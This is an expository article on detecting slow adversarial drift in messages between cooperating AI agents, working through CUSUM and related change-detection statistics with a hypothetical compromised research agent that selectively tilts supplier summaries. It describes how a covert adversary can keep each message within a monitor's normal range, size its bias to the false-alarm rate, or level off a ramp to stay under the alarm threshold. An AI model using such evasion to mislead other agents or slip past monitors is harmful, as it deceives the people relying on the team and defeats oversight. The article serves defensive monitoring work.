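# Detecting slow adversarial drift in messages between cooperating AI agents

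## Messages between AI agents and the problem of slow corruption

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a task and send one another messages. Each agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with its own instructions, memory or tools. Because agents get much of their information from one another's messages, an attacker who controls or influences the messages of one agent, called the compromised agent, can mislead the others. In slow drift, the attacker does this gradually, through changes that are each too small to stand out. The question is whether anyone monitoring the messages could detect the drift in time. The natural tool to try is quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control and studies how to raise an alarm soon after a stream of data changes.

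### How a team of agents works

A typical team works in rounds. In each round, an agent reads messages, does some work, writes its own messages and keeps part of what it read in memory. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates a team of five agents that start with separate shares of the answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of those questions change over time. In every round, each agent asks a randomly chosen colleague five questions and stores the substantive replies. Before it answers a question itself, it looks up the three most relevant entries in its memory. An agent may therefore hear something in one round and repeat it to another agent in the next.

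The simulation also shows why agents cannot simply distrust new information. On questions whose answers changed, agents that kept their first stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy, which is chance level. Agents that gave extra weight to recent entries did substantially better, but relying on new information also leaves them open to false updates.

The team has to produce one result, for example by voting or by letting a lead agent or separate arbiter decide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Each agent held facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. The experiment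 had no adversary. The vote depended on which facts the agents passed on and which ones the other agents took seriously.

Such teams already do substantial work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and they submitted proofs through a common code repository. Nobody steered the team during the run, but it started with 47 lemmas from an earlier proof, and Zhang and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. The earlier proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts at it, the agents lost track of the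 project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared graph of theorem statements to work from.

Both teams worked in mathematics, where the proof assistant Lean checks every step, so a false lemma fails no matter how persuasive the accompanying note is. Most work, such as making purchasing decisions, has no comparable check.

### A supplier report that tilts

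A hypothetical company leaves its purchasing to two agents. Every morning, a research agent reads price lists, delivery records and customer reviews, and sends a planning agent a summary of the available suppliers. The planning agent stores the summary and uses it to place orders, but never sees the underlying documents. Then an adversary gains influence over the research agent, and from that day each summary favors supplier A slightly more than the last. The research agent might leave out a late delivery by A or move a rival's price rise to the first line, so every sentence in the summary may still be true.

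Suppose a monitor scores each summary by how strongly it favours supplier A. This score is the monitored statistic, and its distribution when nothing is wrong is the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker slowly raises the average score by 0.02 a day. A sudden takeover might raise it by 3 overnight.

The simplest monitor scores each summary separately and raises an alarm when the score passes 3. An honest summary passes 3 about once in 740 days. After the sudden takeover, half of all summaries do, so the alarm comes after about two days on average. Five days into the slow drift, the tilt is 0.1 and a given summary has about a one in 540 chance of passing 3, which is close to the honest rate. The tilt reaches a full standard deviation on day 50, and the chance that the monitor has raised no alarm by then is about two in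 three.

The rule fails because it ignores earlier scores. A score of 0.8 is not evidence of drift by itself, but a long run of scores that average slightly above zero is strong evidence. The average of 900 independent scores has a standard deviation one thirtieth that of a single score, so a steady shift of 0.1 would move the average three of its own standard deviations from zero. At one summary a day, collecting 900 scores takes about two and a half years, which is too slow to help the company. A team that exchanges thousands of messages an hour would collect them in less than an hour.

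The planning agent might notice the corruption by itself. Anthropic ran a similar test, in which a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sent false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates, routing accuracy fell to 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 held near 0.85. Stronger models resist better, but the listener could compare several reports, and the false scout eventually contradicted the honest ones. The planning agent has only one report to go on, and a selective summary can mislead it without ever contradicting an honest report.

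Helm and colleagues compared fast and slow corruption in a simulated team of agents. From round 400, one agent began answering colleagues with a set phrase instead of what it knew, and the share of such answers rose to 75% over either 10 rounds or 800. When the increase was fast, the honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered. When it was slow, their accuracy fell gradually and settled at a lower level, and the monitor, whose baseline followed recent data, raised few alarms. Only the frequency of hostile replies changed slowly, and each reply was blatant enough to spot on its own. The supplier summaries are harder to detect because each one stays close to what an honest agent might have written.

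### Alarms, false alarms and delay

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, divide the problem into three parts: a random process, a change point at which its statistical properties change, and a decision maker who watches the process to detect the change. For the company, these are the stream of daily scores, the day the research agent became compromised, and the monitor. A false alarm is an alarm before the change point. The detection delay is the number of messages between the change point and the alarm.

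When scores follow a bell curve, an honest agent can produce any run of scores that a compromised agent could, though rarely. A monitor can therefore rule out false alarms only by never raising an alarm. At the other extreme, a monitor that raises the alarm at the first message has no delay, as Veeravalli and Banerjee point out about early declarations in general, but it hasn't detected any corruption.

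Useful detectors lie between the two, where detecting a change sooner means raising more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with simulated scores whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. The change is too small to see in a plot. They ran CUSUM, a detector that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero. With the alarm threshold at 2, it caught the shift after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

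Defenders usually state their tolerance for false alarms as the mean time to false alarm, γ, which is the average number of messages before an alarm when there is no attack. With a γ of 1,000, the company would get a false alarm about once every three years. The same setting on each of the 999 helpers in the Fermat team would produce roughly one false alarm each time all of them had sent one message.

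Detection delay also needs a standard definition, because it depends on when the change occurs and what the monitor saw just before it. The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed taking the worst case over both, and much of the theory uses that measure. It can look pessimistic for factory machines, because their failures aren't deliberately timed, but an adversary may well choose when to begin the change.

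### How much evidence one message carries

To add up evidence, a detector needs a number for each message. Let *f*₀ be the probability density of the monitored statistic under the baseline and *f*₁ its density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a score *x* is

ℓ(*x*) = log [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)].

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the score is more probable after the change than before it, and negative when it is less probable. For independent messages, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, a sum of 1 means that the messages so far are about 2.7 times as probable under the change as under the baseline.

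For the bell curve the formula becomes very simple. If the change moves the average from 0 to μ standard deviations and leaves the spread alone, then, in the form that Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator*, use,

ℓ(*x*) = μ*x* − μ²/2.

With a tilt of μ = 0.5, a summary that scores 1.2 contributes 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475 units of evidence for corruption. A summary that scores −0.3 contributes −0.275, which is evidence against it.

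These values vary from message to message, but over a long stream the trend in their running total depends on their average. After the change, the average score is μ, so the average evidence per message is μ·μ − μ²/2 = μ²/2. Before the change, the average score is 0 and the average evidence is −μ²/2. The running total therefore tends downward while the agent is honest and upward once it is compromised. Xie and colleagues base their account of CUSUM on this reversal.

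The average evidence per message after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the changed distribution from the baseline. In general,

D(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = ∫ *f*₁(*x*) log [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)] d*x*.

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, in which case no detector can tell them apart. Swapping *f*₁ and *f*₀ usually changes its value, but not when both are bell curves of equal width.

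Slow drift is hard to detect because the evidence, μ²/2, depends on the square of the tilt, so a tilt half as large gives a quarter of the evidence. The table shows this for steady tilts of several sizes.

| Tilt, in standard deviations | Average evidence per message | Messages needed for one unit of evidence, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | less than 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 |
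| 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

The last row is the supplier summary on the first day of the drift, and the second is the same summary on day 50. The row for 0.1 suggests that the delay of 60 observations in the example plotted by Xie and colleagues owed a good deal to luck. Sixty observations at that tilt carry 0.3 units of evidence on average, against a threshold of 2. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of the same size with a different detector, which raised the alarm after about 500 observations.

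By biasing each message less, a patient adversary can push the planning agent further in total before the monitor collects the same amount of evidence. At a tilt of 1, the monitor collects one unit of evidence after two messages, which have pushed the agent by 2 in total. At a tilt of 0.1, it needs 200 messages, and the total push is 20. If harm adds up over messages, the weaker attack does ten times the damage for the same amount of evidence. But a small bias may never be enough to change which supplier gets the order, in which case the weaker attack achieves nothing.

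These figures also overstate the monitor's performance, because they assume that both distributions are known exactly and that messages are independent of one another. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that the output of deployed language models is better seen as a dependent process, since each exchange affects later prompts and decisions. The calculation cannot distinguish an attack from legitimate change, because new tasks or a model update can shift the scores just as an adversary can.

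### What the monitor can read and what the adversary knows

With the least access, a monitor sees only text and computes its score from the same summaries that the planning agent reads. A company that rents its research agent from an outside vendor may get no more than this. Token probabilities, which the model gave to each word fragment it wrote, also show how expected the wording was. Internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes, might contain traces of the corruption that don't appear in the text. But they are specific to each model and often unavailable, so Xie would build monitoring on the observable record first and treat internal signals as an optional refinement.

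The monitor can also question the agents directly. Helm and colleagues' method sends every agent the same set of questions at intervals, turns the answers into embeddings (vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings) and tracks how the whole group's embeddings move. An adversary who could tell the monitor's questions from another agent's might answer the monitor honestly. The honest agents would still provide some evidence of the corruption, because they would repeat to the monitor whatever false answers they had stored.

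The adversary controls some of the messages, and how much it knows about the detector can vary. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) observe in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that traditional analyses assume an adversary who is unaware of the detector and so cannot adapt to it. The adversary in their model knows γ and chooses a shift that stays constant during the attack but is smaller for larger γ. They call the attack covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to γ, which means that a real attack takes as long to set off the alarm as ordinary noise does, to within a constant factor. When the size of the shift doesn't depend on γ, the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ.

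The assumption that the adversary knows γ is modest. If a company has the resources for only one investigation a year, that more or less fixes γ, and an outsider could guess it. A better-informed adversary would also know the monitored statistic and the baseline, and could keep every summary within the monitor's normal range.

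## How evidence is added up over a sudden or gradual change

To catch an adversary who keeps every message within the normal range, a detector must combine weak evidence from many messages without letting a long honest history outweigh a recent change. For a sudden change of known size, there is a statistical method that is optimal under one standard definition of detection delay. A gradual change is harder to handle because its size varies from message to message.

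### Judging each message alone

The company's simplest monitor, which raised an alarm when a single score passed 3, is a Shewhart chart. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, trace the field back to these charts, which Walter Shewhart described in 1931 for factory quality control. In general, a Shewhart chart computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(*x*) of the latest message or batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds a fixed limit. For two bell curves of equal width, ℓ(*x*) rises with *x*, so a limit on ℓ(*x*) is equivalent to a limit on the score.

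Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart maximizes the chance of an alarm at the message where the change begins. But because it ignores earlier messages, it suffers from what they call "information loss".

That loss is small for large changes but severe for small ones. Suppose the mean time to false alarm γ is 10,000 messages, which puts the limit at 3.72 standard deviations. If the average score jumps by 3 standard deviations, the chart raises the alarm after about four messages. If it jumps by 0.5, the average delay is about 1,550 messages, because only about one hostile message in that many exceeds the limit.

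### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It starts from the running total of the evidence,

*S*ₙ = ℓ(*x*₁) + ℓ(*x*₂) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ).

A fixed threshold on the running total *S*ₙ would work badly. Suppose the monitor is looking for a tilt of μ = 0.5. The total then falls by 0.125 per message on average before the change and rises by the same amount after it. After 1,000 honest messages the total is near −125, and it would take about 1,000 hostile messages to bring it back to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, gives this delay as the reason for resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

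Page's remedy is to measure how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far:

*W*ₙ = *S*ₙ − min(*S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ), with *S*₀ = 0.

Because the total tends to fall before the change and rise after it, its lowest point is a natural estimate of when the change began. *W*ₙ is also the largest sum of evidence from any possible starting point to the present. CUSUM therefore compares "no change yet" with a change at the best-supported starting point.

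The monitor doesn't need to store the history to do this. If the latest message takes the total to a new low, *W*ₙ is zero. Otherwise the low point stays where it was, and *W*ₙ moves by exactly the evidence in the latest message. Both cases fit in one line:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)), with *W*₀ = 0.

The alarm comes at the first message where *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. The next table shows the calculation for six made-up supplier scores, with ℓ(*x*) = 0.5*x* − 0.125.

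| Message | Score | Evidence ℓ(*x*) | Plain total *S*ₙ | CUSUM *W*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.625 | −0.550 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.475 | −0.075 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.275 | −0.175 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.825 | 0.650 | 1.200 |

The second message's low score cancels the little evidence from the first, and CUSUM starts again from zero. By the sixth message, CUSUM has added up 1.2 units of evidence for a change that began at message 3, while the earlier low score still reduces the plain total.

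Writing the evidence as ℓ(*x*) = μ(*x* − μ/2) shows that a score counts towards an alarm only if it exceeds μ/2. Engineers call this amount the allowance. Dividing everything by μ gives the version that quality-control manuals use, which works directly in units of the score:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − μ/2), with an alarm at *h*/μ.

The allowance subtracted from each score is half the shift that the monitor is meant to detect. If a steady shift is smaller than the allowance, the total still tends to fall. Without an allowance, honest scores would push the total up as often as down, and chance alone would soon carry it over the threshold. A threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 messages with an allowance of 0.25 would give about one per 200 without it. The radio-signal paper describes the same problem with a statistic that averages zero before the change, and the usual fix, which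 is to add a negative bias.

### How long the alarm takes

CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's worst-case measure of delay. Theorists settle for a worst case because, as Tartakovsky and colleagues point out, no rule minimizes the average delay for every possible change point at once. Write *T* for the message at which the alarm comes, ν for the first hostile message, and E_ν for the average when the change begins there. Lorden's criterion, from 1971, is

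J(*T*) = sup over ν and over *x*₁, …, *x*_ν₋₁ of E_ν[(*T* − ν + 1)⁺ | *x*₁, …, *x*_ν₋₁],

where "sup" means the largest value (leaving out histories that have zero probability) and the plus sign means that alarms before the change contribute zero. The task is to make J(*T*) as small as possible among all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ. (An e-process, a different kind of running evidence, instead bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm.)

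For CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves *W* at zero when the change begins, because leftover evidence can only bring the alarm forward. An adversary who somehow knew the value of *W* could start the change at such a moment, but Lorden's criterion already assumes the worst history.

Lorden showed that as γ grows, the best achievable worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / D(*f*₁‖*f*₀),

the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm divided by the KL divergence. CUSUM with its threshold at ln γ reaches this limit. In 1986, George Moustakides proved a stronger result: CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided that the threshold makes the mean time to false alarm equal to γ. Both theorems assume independent messages, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is sudden and permanent.

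The first-order formula, ln γ / D, is easy to use, but can be far off for small shifts. More accurate formulas exist for Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a stream of bell-curve scores. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use them to study an adversary who chooses the shift knowing γ. For a shift of μ and a threshold of *h*,

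mean time to false alarm = (2/μ²)(eʰ − *h* − 1),

detection delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + *h* − 1).

The first expression grows exponentially with *h* and the second only linearly, so CUSUM can make false alarms rare without slowing detection much.

For example, if γ = 10,000 and μ = 0.5, then 2/μ² is 8 and the threshold must satisfy eʰ − *h* − 1 = 1,250, which gives *h* ≈ 7.14. The delay is 8 × (7.14 − 1), or about 49 messages. The Shewhart chart needed about 1,550 for the same shift and γ. Doubling γ to 20,000 would add only five or six messages to CUSUM's delay.

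The first-order formula gives a delay of 9.21 / 0.125, or about 74 messages, which is 50% longer. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. Setting *h* to ln γ = 9.21 guarantees at least 10,000 messages between false alarms, but in this case it would give about 80,000. The threshold would therefore be higher than necessary, which would lengthen the delay.

Real messages arrive one at a time, so the Brownian formulas are also approximations. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed the delays for separate observations by solving integral equations numerically. They also computed them for CUSUM's main rival, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM picks the best-supported starting point for the change. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible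 starting points, and it too has a simple update:

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) e^ℓ(*x*ₙ), with *R*₀ = 0.

The table gives worst-case delays in messages for γ = 10,000. The last two columns come from Moustakides and colleagues.

| Shift | First-order formula | Brownian formula | CUSUM, numerical | Shiryaev–Roberts, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 52.3 |
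| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 | 605 | 684 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 | 5,637 | 7,227 |

The Brownian formula is nearly exact throughout, while the first-order formula gives a delay three times too long at a shift of 0.1 and is useless at 0.01. There it gives a delay of 184,000 messages, which is impossible because noise alone sets off an alarm every γ = 10,000 messages on average. The theorem is still correct, but it describes what happens when the shift stays fixed and γ grows without limit, and at a shift of 0.01 a γ of 10,000 is far too small for it to be accurate. The last row also shows that CUSUM achieves little against a tiny shift, since an alarm after a real change comes less than twice as fast as one from noise.

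Shiryaev–Roberts detects a change sooner than CUSUM when the change comes long after monitoring began and the monitor has restarted after each of many false alarms. In that setting, its delay for a shift of 0.01 is 3,961 messages, compared with 4,713 for CUSUM. For a shift of 0.5, the delays differ by less than one message (44.9 and 45.5), so a defender who expects moderate shifts can choose either.

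### Looking for the wrong shift

The defender of an agent team doesn't know how large a bias the adversary will choose. If the monitor looks for a shift of μ and the actual shift is δ, the average evidence per hostile message is

μδ − μ²/2 = δ²/2 − (μ − δ)²/2.

The second form shows that a wrong guess lowers the average evidence by half the squared error. A similar loss occurs with any distributions. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) shows that evidence calculated with a wrong guess at the distribution after the change never exceeds the KL divergence on average.

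When δ is less than half of μ, the average evidence is negative even during a real attack. *W* then keeps returning to zero, and only a chance run of high scores can raise the alarm. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows this failure in a simulated run and reports that it makes the delay very long. The next table extends the Brownian formulas to such cases. Each column is for a CUSUM designed for one shift, with its threshold set for γ = 10,000, and the entries are approximate average delays, measured in number of messages.

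| Actual shift | Designed for 0.1 | Designed for 0.5 | Designed for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 605 | 1,490 | 2,820 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 49 | 73 |
| 1 | 42 | 18 | 15 |

When the real shift is small, a monitor designed for a much larger one detects it late. A monitor designed for a shift of 1 takes more than 2,000 extra messages to notice a shift of 0.1. Designing for too small a shift can multiply the delay by a similar factor, but it adds few messages. If harm grows with both the size of the bias and the number of messages, a defender worried about slow drift should favour designing for the small shift.

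An error in the baseline can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose honest scores average 0.3 instead of the assumed 0, and the allowance is 0.25. The total then climbs even without an attack, and a CUSUM designed for a false alarm every 10,000 messages raises one about every 130. According to *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection*, only a very large threshold can restore a long time between false alarms. In this example, the threshold would have to rise from about 7 to about 255, and detecting a hostile shift of 0.5 on top of the honest 0.3 would then take around 930 messages instead of 49.

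### Why gradual change breaks the recursion

The size of a slow drift changes over time, so a detector can't be designed for just one size. According to *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), methods built for abrupt change may detect a gradual one late or miss it, because no single post-change model fits the data. A detector can instead use a model of the drift itself, such as an average score that rises by a fixed amount with each message. The likelihood can still be calculated this way, but not with CUSUM's one-line update.

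The update relies on the change being sudden. When every hostile message has the same distribution, the latest message adds the same evidence for every possible starting point. If a change starting at message 40 is better supported than one starting at message 20, later messages cannot reverse that, so the monitor can discard message 20 as a starting point. With a gradual change, the evidence from the latest message depends on how long ago the drift is assumed to have begun. A very high score supports an early start more than a recent one, so it can make an early starting point plausible again after previous scores had made it look unlikely.

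*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a three-message example. Honest scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and after the change point the average grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each message. The scores are 1, 0 and 10. After the second score, the evidence total is 0 for a change starting at message 2 and −3.2 for one starting at message 1. After the third score, the totals are about 14 for message 2 and 34 for message 1. A monitor that kept only the higher total after the second score would have discarded message 1, the starting point with the most evidence after the third.

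The monitor could keep a separate total for every possible starting point, but the list would grow for as long as the monitoring continued. Window-limited CUSUM keeps only recent starting points. If ℓ(*x*ᵢ; *k*) is the evidence in message *i* for a change that began at message *k*, the statistic is

*W*ₙ = max over the last *m* starting points *k* of [ℓ(*x*ₖ; *k*) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ; *k*)].

With each new message, the rule updates *m* totals and drops the oldest. The statistician Tze Leung Lai analyzed this rule in 1998 for data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that his theory replaces each probability density with one conditional on all earlier observations. To apply it, a defender would need a model of how each score depends on all earlier messages, both for an honest agent and for a compromised one.

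Lai's results require the average evidence per message to converge to a constant, which never happens when the drift grows steadily. Liang and colleagues remove this restriction. They define a growth function *g*(*n*) as the average total KL divergence accumulated over the first *n* messages after the change. This function is a straight line for a sudden change and curves upward for a drift that keeps growing.

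Their main theorem assumes independent messages, a fixed and known baseline, and a known path for the drift. The growth function must rise faster than the logarithm of *n*, and the accumulated randomness in the evidence must become small compared with the evidence itself. They also require that a story with too late a starting point should still gather evidence about as fast as the true one. Under these conditions, when γ is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

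*g*⁻¹(ln γ),

the number of messages after which the average evidence reaches ln γ. Window-limited CUSUM achieves this delay to first order if its threshold is ln γ and its window is at least as long as the delay. Any window length keeps the mean time to false alarm at γ or more with that threshold, so too short a window costs only speed.

In simulations where the average grew exponentially, windows of 12, 25 and 100 gave nearly identical results. Liang and colleagues also simulated a change that is largest at the start and then fades. Short windows did noticeably worse in that case because the monitor had to combine weak evidence over a long stretch.

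If the average score shrinks back towards the baseline as fast as one over the square root of the number of messages, total evidence grows only logarithmically and the theory's conditions fail. The guarantee therefore does not cover an adversary who pushes briefly and then backs off quickly, though the total bias from such an attack also grows more slowly than from a steady one.

### Estimating an unknown drift

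A defender won't know the drift's path, so the first option is to specify a family of paths, such as ramps of different slopes, and have the monitor use the best-fitting slope for each possible starting point. Statisticians call this a generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR. Liang and colleagues prove that the window-limited GLR rule is as good to first order as a rule given the true path, provided the threshold is slightly higher and a further smoothness condition holds. In their simulations, which tried 50 values of the unknown parameter, detection delays came close to those of a rule given the true value when the window was long enough.

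They also applied the method to US counts of new COVID-19 cases from June 2021. The previous 20 days served as the baseline, and the family of paths described how a new wave typically grows. The statistic stayed near zero and then crossed its threshold decisively around late July in all three places they monitored: Wayne County, New York City and Hamilton County. Epidemiologists could learn the shape of the curve from earlier waves, and they didn't face an opponent who could choose a different shape.

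Xie, Moustakides and Xie propose a cheaper option, which they also call window-limited CUSUM although it works differently. They keep the one-line update and plug in an estimate of the shift, μ̂, calculated from the *w* messages just before the current one. For bell-curve scores the update becomes

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁) + μ̂*x*ₙ − μ̂²/2.

The estimate of the shift must leave out the message the monitor is about to judge. If it were based on that message alone, the best-fitting shift would be the message's score, *x*, and the evidence would be *x*²/2. This is never negative and averages 0.5 for honest messages, so the total would climb without any attack. Xie, Moustakides and Xie prove that if the estimate uses only earlier messages, a threshold of ln γ still keeps the mean time to false alarm at γ or more.

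The theory covers a sudden change of unknown size. It assumes a known baseline, an unbiased estimator whose error variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*w*, and a set of possible shifts that excludes zero. The last condition means the defender has to name the smallest shift worth detecting. If the window grows with γ, but more slowly than ln γ, the rule's detection delay matches, to first order, that of a CUSUM designed for the true shift.

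For bell-curve scores that shift by μ, estimating the shift from a window of *w* messages reduces the average evidence per hostile message from μ²/2 to about μ²/2 − 1/(2*w*). The evidence is positive only if the window is longer than 1/μ² messages, which is 4 for a shift of 0.5, 100 for a shift of 0.1 and 2,500 for a shift of 0.02. A longer window gives a better estimate but takes longer to fill with hostile messages. The best length is proportional to the square root of ln γ. For γ = 10,000, the formula for the best length gives about 17 messages for a shift of 0.5 and about 430 for a shift of 0.1.

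Since the best window depends on the unknown shift, one proposal is to run every window length from 1 up to a maximum *W*ₘₐₓ in parallel and raise the threshold to ln(*W*ₘₐₓγ). Trying 50 lengths at γ = 10,000 would raise the threshold from 9.2 to 13.1. The number of operations per message grows in proportion to the longest window, while the GLR rule needs a longer window and a number of operations proportional to its square. This difference matters for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but much less for messages from a language model, which already take vastly more computation to generate than a few thousand additions.

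A third approach is to assume nothing about the path the change takes. In *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks*, Zhang and Wang (2018) consider an attacker who falsifies meter readings in a power grid and may change both the set of meters and the size of the false data at every step. Their detector re-estimates the attack each time. Doing this exactly takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the number of meters, so they developed a relaxed version in which the number grows only linearly.

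They also set a lower bound on the size of attack that matters, which plays much the same role as the allowance. A detector that fits a new attack to every reading can follow any path, but it needs a fairly high bound. For a single bell-curve score and an upward bias, the total climbs even on honest messages unless the bound is at least about half a standard deviation. The detector is therefore poorly suited to slow drift, in which the bias may stay below that level for a long time.

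### A linear ramp

The simplest slow drift is a ramp. After the change point, the average score rises by *a* standard deviations with each message, so that the offset after *t* messages is *at*. Message *t* then carries (*at*)²/2 units of evidence on average. Adding these up gives

*g*(*t*) ≈ *a*²*t*³/6,

which meets Liang and colleagues' conditions. Setting it equal to ln γ gives a rough detection delay:

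*t* ≈ (6 ln γ / *a*²)^(1/3).

The supplier summaries tilt by 0.02 a day. At the same false-alarm rate as the single-score monitor, one in about 740 days, the formula gives a delay of about 46 days, by which time the tilt is 0.93. The single-score monitor has an even chance of raising the alarm by about day 60. CUSUM's advantage is much smaller here than for a sudden shift of 0.5, because a tilt that keeps growing eventually produces scores that stand out one by one.

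The next table uses γ = 10,000. The total push is the sum of the offsets up to the alarm, *at*²/2, and is a crude measure of harm. The figures are illustrative and assume the monitor knows the slope.

| Slope per message | Messages to alarm | Offset at alarm | Total push by then | Single-score monitor, median messages to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 | 34 | about 160 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 | 73 | about 900 |
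| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 | 156 | about 3,400 |

A ramp that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect. When the monitor detects it, the offset is less than half as large, but the total push on the receiving agent, summed over all messages, is more than twice as large. The slower ramp therefore does more damage if harm adds up over messages, but the alarm may come before the offset is large enough to change an order.

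Even so, the gain from patience is far smaller with a ramp than the tenfold gain with a steady bias, because a ramp's offset keeps growing, so each new message provides stronger evidence than the last.

The delays in the table are probably somewhat long, for the same reason that the first-order formula gave 74 messages instead of 49. An ordinary CUSUM designed for a sudden shift provides a check. If it is designed for a shift of 0.2, its allowance is 0.1, so with a slope of 0.001 its total begins to trend upward 100 messages into the ramp. Based on the average evidence, ignoring random variation, it reaches the threshold about 330 messages into the ramp. That is sooner than the 381 in the table, even though this detector has the wrong model of the attack. Losing the one-line update is therefore less of a handicap than the theory might suggest, as long as the allowance is small.

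Designing a CUSUM to look for a larger shift can delay detection of a ramp, especially when the slope is small. For the ramp with slope 0.01, CUSUMs designed for shifts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 all need between about 78 and 91 messages by the same calculation. For the ramp with slope 0.001, they need about 330, 420 and 630 messages, respectively. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 3 would be a sensible choice against a sudden takeover, but on this slower ramp its total would not begin to trend upward until message 1,500.

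The method of Xie, Moustakides and Xie should also work on a slow ramp, though their theorems don't cover one. With a window of 100 messages and a slope of 0.001, the estimated shift trails the true one by only about 0.05. This lag and the noise in the estimate would delay the alarm from 381 messages to a little over 400.

These calculations all assume that the ramp rises until the alarm sounds, but an adversary can level it off earlier. If the ramp with slope 0.001 levels off at an offset of 0.1, it produces only about 0.17 units of evidence before that point. Each further message adds 0.005, so the evidence doesn't reach ln γ until about message 1,900, when the total push is around 186. Re-estimating the monitor's baseline from recent messages would make detection harder, because the offset may have become part of the baseline by then.

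## What can be measured in an agent's messages

CUSUM works on numbers, so a defender first has to turn each message into a score. The earlier examples assumed how far an attack would shift that score, but the size of the shift depends on what the monitor measures. If the score hardly changes when an agent becomes compromised, CUSUM has almost no deviation to add up.

The main candidates are the position of a message's embedding, the uncertainty and internal activations of the model that wrote it, and a second language model's assessment of the message. A monitor can also score the agents' answers to fixed questions, as Helm and colleagues do.

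### The text sets a limit

A score computed from a message cannot carry more evidence than the message itself. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It follows from splitting the KL divergence of the text into two parts:

D(text) = D(score) + average D(text, given the score).

The last term is the evidence that remains in the text after accounting for the score. It is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so D(score) can't exceed D(text).

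Suppose honest summaries mention a late delivery by supplier A half the time, compromised ones mention it a quarter of the time, and nothing else about them differs. A monitor that checks for the mention gets about 0.13 units of evidence per summary on average. No other score can get more, because the mention is the only difference, and a score based only on the summary's tone gets none.

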